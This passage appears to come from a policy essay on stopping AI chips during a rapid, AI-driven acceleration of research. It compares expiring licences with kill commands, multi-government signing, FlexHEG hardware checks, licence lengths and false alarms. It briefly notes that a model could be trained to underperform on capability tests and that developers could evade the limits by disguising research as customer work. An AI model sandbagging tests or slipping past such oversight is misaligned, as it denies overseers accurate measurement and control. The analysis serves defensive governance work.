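Chips with expiring licences stop unless someone decides to renew the licences, whereas a kill command requires someone to decide to stop the chips. This difference matters most when officials disagree. Suppose they have evidence of an acceleration and argue about it for a week. If stopping the chips takes an agreed order, the argument delays the response by a week. But if officials withhold renewals while they argue, the chips stop when their licences expire, however long the argument lasts.

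In the improvised chain, this would save the seven-day decision time. At ten times today's pace, with r = 1.5, software would improve 4.2-fold instead of 7.7-fold before the chips stopped. Officials would still have to decide to suspend renewals, but that is easier than deciding on a permanent shutdown because they can reverse it by issuing new licences. The advantage would disappear if the law let a developer keep renewing until the authority had finished its review.

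The change of default also affects shared control. Suppose three governments each hold a signing key.

| Signatures required | Governments needed to stop chips with a kill command | Refusals needed to stop chips by blocking renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

If all three governments must agree, one holdout can block a kill command, which keeps the chips running, or block a licence renewal, which stops them. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that if one signature is enough to renew, the chips stop only when every government refuses. When a renewal needs k signatures out of n, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to stop the chips.

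Requiring two signatures out of three gives the same numbers in both columns, but a government that doesn't answer still favours the default. If one government wants to stop, one wants to continue and the third doesn't answer, neither a kill command nor a renewal gets two signatures. Chips that run until they receive a kill command therefore keep running, while chips that need a renewal stop.

A government that can block renewals can also demand concessions in exchange for its signature. Aarne and Petrie address this problem in their work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a design commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out and can block the chip if it breaks a rule. The rules are part of the second processor's firmware, and each version expires after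 a set time, perhaps three months. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, all the approving governments must sign any new rules, but a majority can extend the old ones.

That would prevent one government from stopping everyone's chips. It would also partly restore the old default, because a majority that didn't want to stop could keep extending rules that were too weak to handle an acceleration.

A government might also claim to have refused a renewal while secretly signing one for its own developer. Proving that nobody signed would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative because it has no prototype and nobody has settled what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. For a renewal, that determines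 whether the chips stop.

### Rules that need no new decision

Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare their response in advance and activate it as evidence emerges. An authority could go further with a rule that stops licence renewals, or blocks some of the chips' work, as soon as a condition is met. The table compares four such rules.

| Rule | What the chip can check | What people must judge |
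|---|---|---|
| Renewal only with a fresh report | Who signed the renewal and when it expires | Whether the report is true |
| Cap on capability growth within a period | Whether a model took a set test, and its score | Whether the test measures the right abilities, and where to set the cap |
| Limit on chips doing automated research | Which model a chip is running | Whether the work is AI research |
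| Cap on training computation | How many operations went into a model | How far to lower the cap as software improves |

A simple licence could enforce the first rule. The others need FlexHEG or something similar, which nobody has built to the necessary standard. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) mention work on a proof of concept costing under $5,000 a unit, but it was not intended to meet all their security requirements.

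The authority could require a fresh report by making an embedded evaluator one of the signatories for each renewal. The evaluator would review the company's efficiency data every week and sign only if the pace was within an agreed limit. A company that shut the evaluator out would get no signature, so it could not gain time by hiding its data. If all the licences expired on the day of the review, shutting down the chips would take no extra time. At eight times today's pace, the chips would stop after about ten days on average, compared with 14 days in the prepared chain.

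Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period, which is closer to what the authority cares about. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could enforce such a limit by requiring regular tests during training and halting training if the model's score passed a threshold. The same hardware could count the operations that went into the model. Comparing the score with the count would show whether the developer was reaching the same ability with less computation, which ordinary chip meters can't show.

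Suppose the cap allowed algorithmic efficiency to double each quarter. Efficiency now grows about 1.6-fold a quarter, so progress at today's pace would stay under the cap. At eight times that pace, the developer would reach the cap in about 17 days. An evaluator who reviewed the data weekly would probably notice the speed-up sooner, but a fixed cap avoids an argument about whether the trend has really changed.

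The test is the weak point. A developer could train a model to underperform on it, and Petrie and colleagues say preventing this is a very difficult open problem. A test during training would also miss gains from better scaffolding. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet defined an intelligence explosion precisely enough to measure one, so officials would have to choose a cap without knowing exactly what level of growth is dangerous.

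Unlike the other rules, a limit on chips doing automated research could slow an acceleration before anyone noticed it. If the developer in the opening case could use only 20,000 of its 100,000 chips for this purpose, at ten automated researchers per chip, it could run 200,000 researchers instead of a million. In the simple growth model, that would reduce a tenfold pace to about twofold, or to 3.8-fold if λ is 0.6. The authority would have to keep lowering the limit as software improved, because once each chip could run five times as many researchers, 20,000 chips would again support a million.

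Enforcing it would also be difficult. Petrie suggests that future licences could permit only particular models or approved workloads. But an AI agent that writes code may do much the same computation whether it is repairing a bank's software or improving a training method. Petrie and colleagues accept that chips can't verify who benefits from the computation. They suggest requiring an authenticated connection to a human user to stop developers from disguising one model's output as a person's request. That could also make it harder to pass off internal research as customer work, but auditors would still need to check that the customers were real.

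The last rule in the table is the "Compute Pause Button", a global system for preventing training runs above a set number of operations, which Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Since any fixed threshold weakens as software improves, they want an expert panel to revise it, using tests that show when a model reaches a given performance with less computation. If software improved at ten times today's pace, the threshold would be too high by a factor of 4.4 after 30 days, so the panel would have to meet very often.

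A training threshold also does little about automated researchers, which are trained models running on many chips. The licences in the same proposal suit a software-driven acceleration better, because an authority could refuse to renew a chip's entire computing budget, whatever the chip was doing. Chan and colleagues cite *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, on verifying agreements to pace AI progress and on deterring rivals from scaling up automated research.

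### How short should a licence be?

Over five years, a chip needs about 60 renewals with monthly licences and about 1,800 with daily ones. Daily licences reduce the average time a chip keeps running after a refusal from 15 days to 12 hours. With the prepared chain's detection and decision times, and progress at ten times today's pace, software would improve 1.9-fold before the chips stopped under daily licences, compared with 5.4-fold under monthly ones. At the start of full automation, it would improve 1.06-fold instead of 1.14-fold, so daily licences would help very little at that stage.

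Shorter licences need more renewals, which means more chances for a renewal to fail. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 fails and stops the chip until someone fixes the problem. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, monthly licences would stop about ten chips a month, and daily licences would stop about ten a day. GPUs already fail often, so an operator could probably cope with either rate. A failure of the renewal service would be much worse, because it could stop every chip.

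The risk from such a failure depends less on the number of renewals than on how much permission each chip has left when it renews. The table assumes that chips renew at staggered times.

| Licence | Average delay after a refusal | First chips stop if the service fails | All chips stop if the service fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, used up before renewal | 15 days | Almost immediately | After 30 days |
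| Daily, used up before renewal | 12 hours | Almost immediately | After 1 day |
| Three-day allowance, topped up daily | 2.5 days | After 2 days | After 3 days |

The three-day allowance looks like the best compromise. It stops chips six times sooner than the monthly licence, yet a failure of less than two days would interrupt nobody's work. With the monthly licence, even a short failure would stop some chips. The three-day allowance does take two days longer to stop chips than daily licences that chips use up first, which at the tenfold pace would raise the gain from 1.9-fold to 2.1-fold.

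Daily renewal rules out some simpler designs. Petrie calculates that a security block would need about 2,000 bits of one-time memory to permanently record every licence used over five years of daily renewals, far more than his firmware design could probably spare.

An authority could also start with long licences and shorten them as AI took over more of the research. FlexHEG allows for this, since each firmware update sets its own lifetime, and Aarne and Petrie expect lifetimes to shorten if AI starts to develop quickly. But the authority can't shorten a licence it has already issued. If it switched from monthly to daily licences on the day an acceleration began, some chips could still run for almost a month, so it would have to switch while progress still looked normal.

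### False alarms

An automatic rule can stop chips by mistake. If each weekly efficiency test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 41%. Stopping a leading developer's chips that often for no reason would soon turn the industry and its customers against the rule.

The authority could require two bad results in a row. If the errors were independent, the yearly chance of a false stop would fall to about 0.5%. At eight times today's pace, software would improve by a further factor of 1.3 in the extra week. That delay seems acceptable, although errors in successive tests may share a cause, which would make the second test less useful.

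Mistakenly refusing a licence also does less damage than a false tampering alarm. In the 2024 FlexHEG design, a chip that detects a break-in permanently disables itself. A chip with an expired licence can run again once it gets a new one, so the owner loses only the idle time and any unsaved work.

### Abuse and foreign control

The power to refuse renewals could give one company or country an advantage over another. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed mechanism to slow research at every company except a favoured one. Aarne and Petrie worry that a majority could write international rules to throttle a kind of chip used mainly by one state. They also describe a more dangerous case, in which a government finds a way to unlock its own chips and then blocks renewals for everyone else's.

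Rules that apply equally to everyone leave less room for favouritism than case-by-case refusals. Another safeguard is to accept a renewal signed by any one of several governments, so that no single government or majority can shut down a rival's chips. But if AI progress accelerated, a developer's own government could keep signing, which could defeat the purpose of the licence. I think this is the hardest problem in designing shared control, because the arrangements that best prevent a wrongful stop also make a justified one harder.

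Many countries would object to any system that let a foreign authority disable their chips. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones. Petrie and colleagues describe a less intrusive option called a binding commitment, in which owners voluntarily place their chips under a rule they can't remove for a fixed time. Two rivals could each accept the same limit on condition that the other did. If both promised to renew well before the commitments ran out, a failure to renew would give the other side some warning. But neither could tighten the limit on the other's chips if progress suddenly accelerated.

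FlexHEG's designers also suggest a guaranteed baseline of use that no authority could take away. After its permission expired, a chip could still work in a small cluster or run models that an authority had approved as safe. This would protect hospitals and small businesses, but it might also protect automated research. A developer could divide 100,000 chips into 12,500 clusters of eight and still run about a million automated researchers, because the researchers don't need fast links to one another. An approved model could also turn out to be good at AI research, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that irrevocable approval is risky because a model's dangers may emerge later. The baseline would therefore have to limit how many chips each owner could use in total, as well as the size of each cluster, and someone would have to check who owned the chips.

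### Stolen keys and routine approval

A thief with the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, so chips that should stop by default would keep running. Petrie's main proposed protection is to require several independent parties to sign. He also suggests keeping the keys in specialised security hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock all of them.

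Splitting the power to renew licences among several keys can protect against both theft and loss. If a renewal needs signatures from any three of five keys, a thief must steal three, and the chips can still renew after two have been destroyed. Requiring all five would make theft harder, but losing one key without a backup would stop every chip permanently.

If licence renewals were approved routinely, chips would keep running until someone intervened, much as they would with a kill command, even if no one had stolen a key. Daily licences for 100,000 chips would require about 180 million renewals over five years, far too many for people to examine. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect approval to be automatic in normal conditions and refused only in high-risk cases.

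One solution is to make the automatic approval expire too. Software could sign the daily licences, but only while it had a weekly authorisation from people who had seen the latest report. If they didn't renew the authorisation, the software would stop signing. This would require 52 human decisions a year for each developer, which is manageable. Officials might still sign out of habit after two uneventful years, so each authorisation should at least record the measured pace of progress and the name of the person who checked it.

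### Slowing chips or pausing only research

A rule might be more acceptable if it slowed the chips first and let people decide whether to stop them completely. Suppose a bad test result automatically cut a developer's chips to 10% of their performance. In the simple growth model, software progress at ten times today's pace would fall to today's pace. During a week of debate over a complete stop, software would then improve by about 3.5% instead of 41%. With λ = 0.6, it would improve by about 9%. Most of the benefit would come immediately, and after a false alarm the developer would still have some capacity for urgent work.

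Pausing only research would disrupt customers less. Aarne and Petrie suggest separating chips for research and development from those that serve users, so that a government's veto would apply only to the first group. Developers would have to separate the chips before an emergency, and the customer chips would need a lock restricting them to approved models. Otherwise, a developer could move its automated researchers to those chips when the research chips stopped. Recognising research would still be difficult, so I would trust a general slowdown more than a selective pause when the developer had a strong reason to cheat.

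### The delay that remains

The next table shows how much daily licences and a rule set in advance could shorten the three chains. It assumes that renewals stop as soon as the authority has evidence and that chips use up each licence before renewing.

| Chain | Original delay | New delay | Change in software gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared | 14 days | 10.5 days | From 2.2-fold to 1.8-fold at the tenfold pace |
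| Improvised | 30 days | 13.5 days | From 7.7-fold to 2.1-fold at the tenfold pace |
| Slow | 300 days | 212.5 days | From 7.7-fold to 3.6-fold from the start of full automation |

Detection now accounts for at least 95% of the time in every chain. The improvised chain benefits most, and its gain falls below the threefold limit used earlier. The slow chain still exceeds that limit because no licence can offset the seven-month wait for an audit summary.

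Requiring a fresh report every week would help the slow chain because someone would have to check the pace of progress each week. Detection would then take about ten days if the pace jumped to eight times today's, but still about 29 weeks if it rose gradually. A standing limit on the chips used for automated research could slow progress during those months, before tests had shown any acceleration, provided that auditors could tell research from other work.
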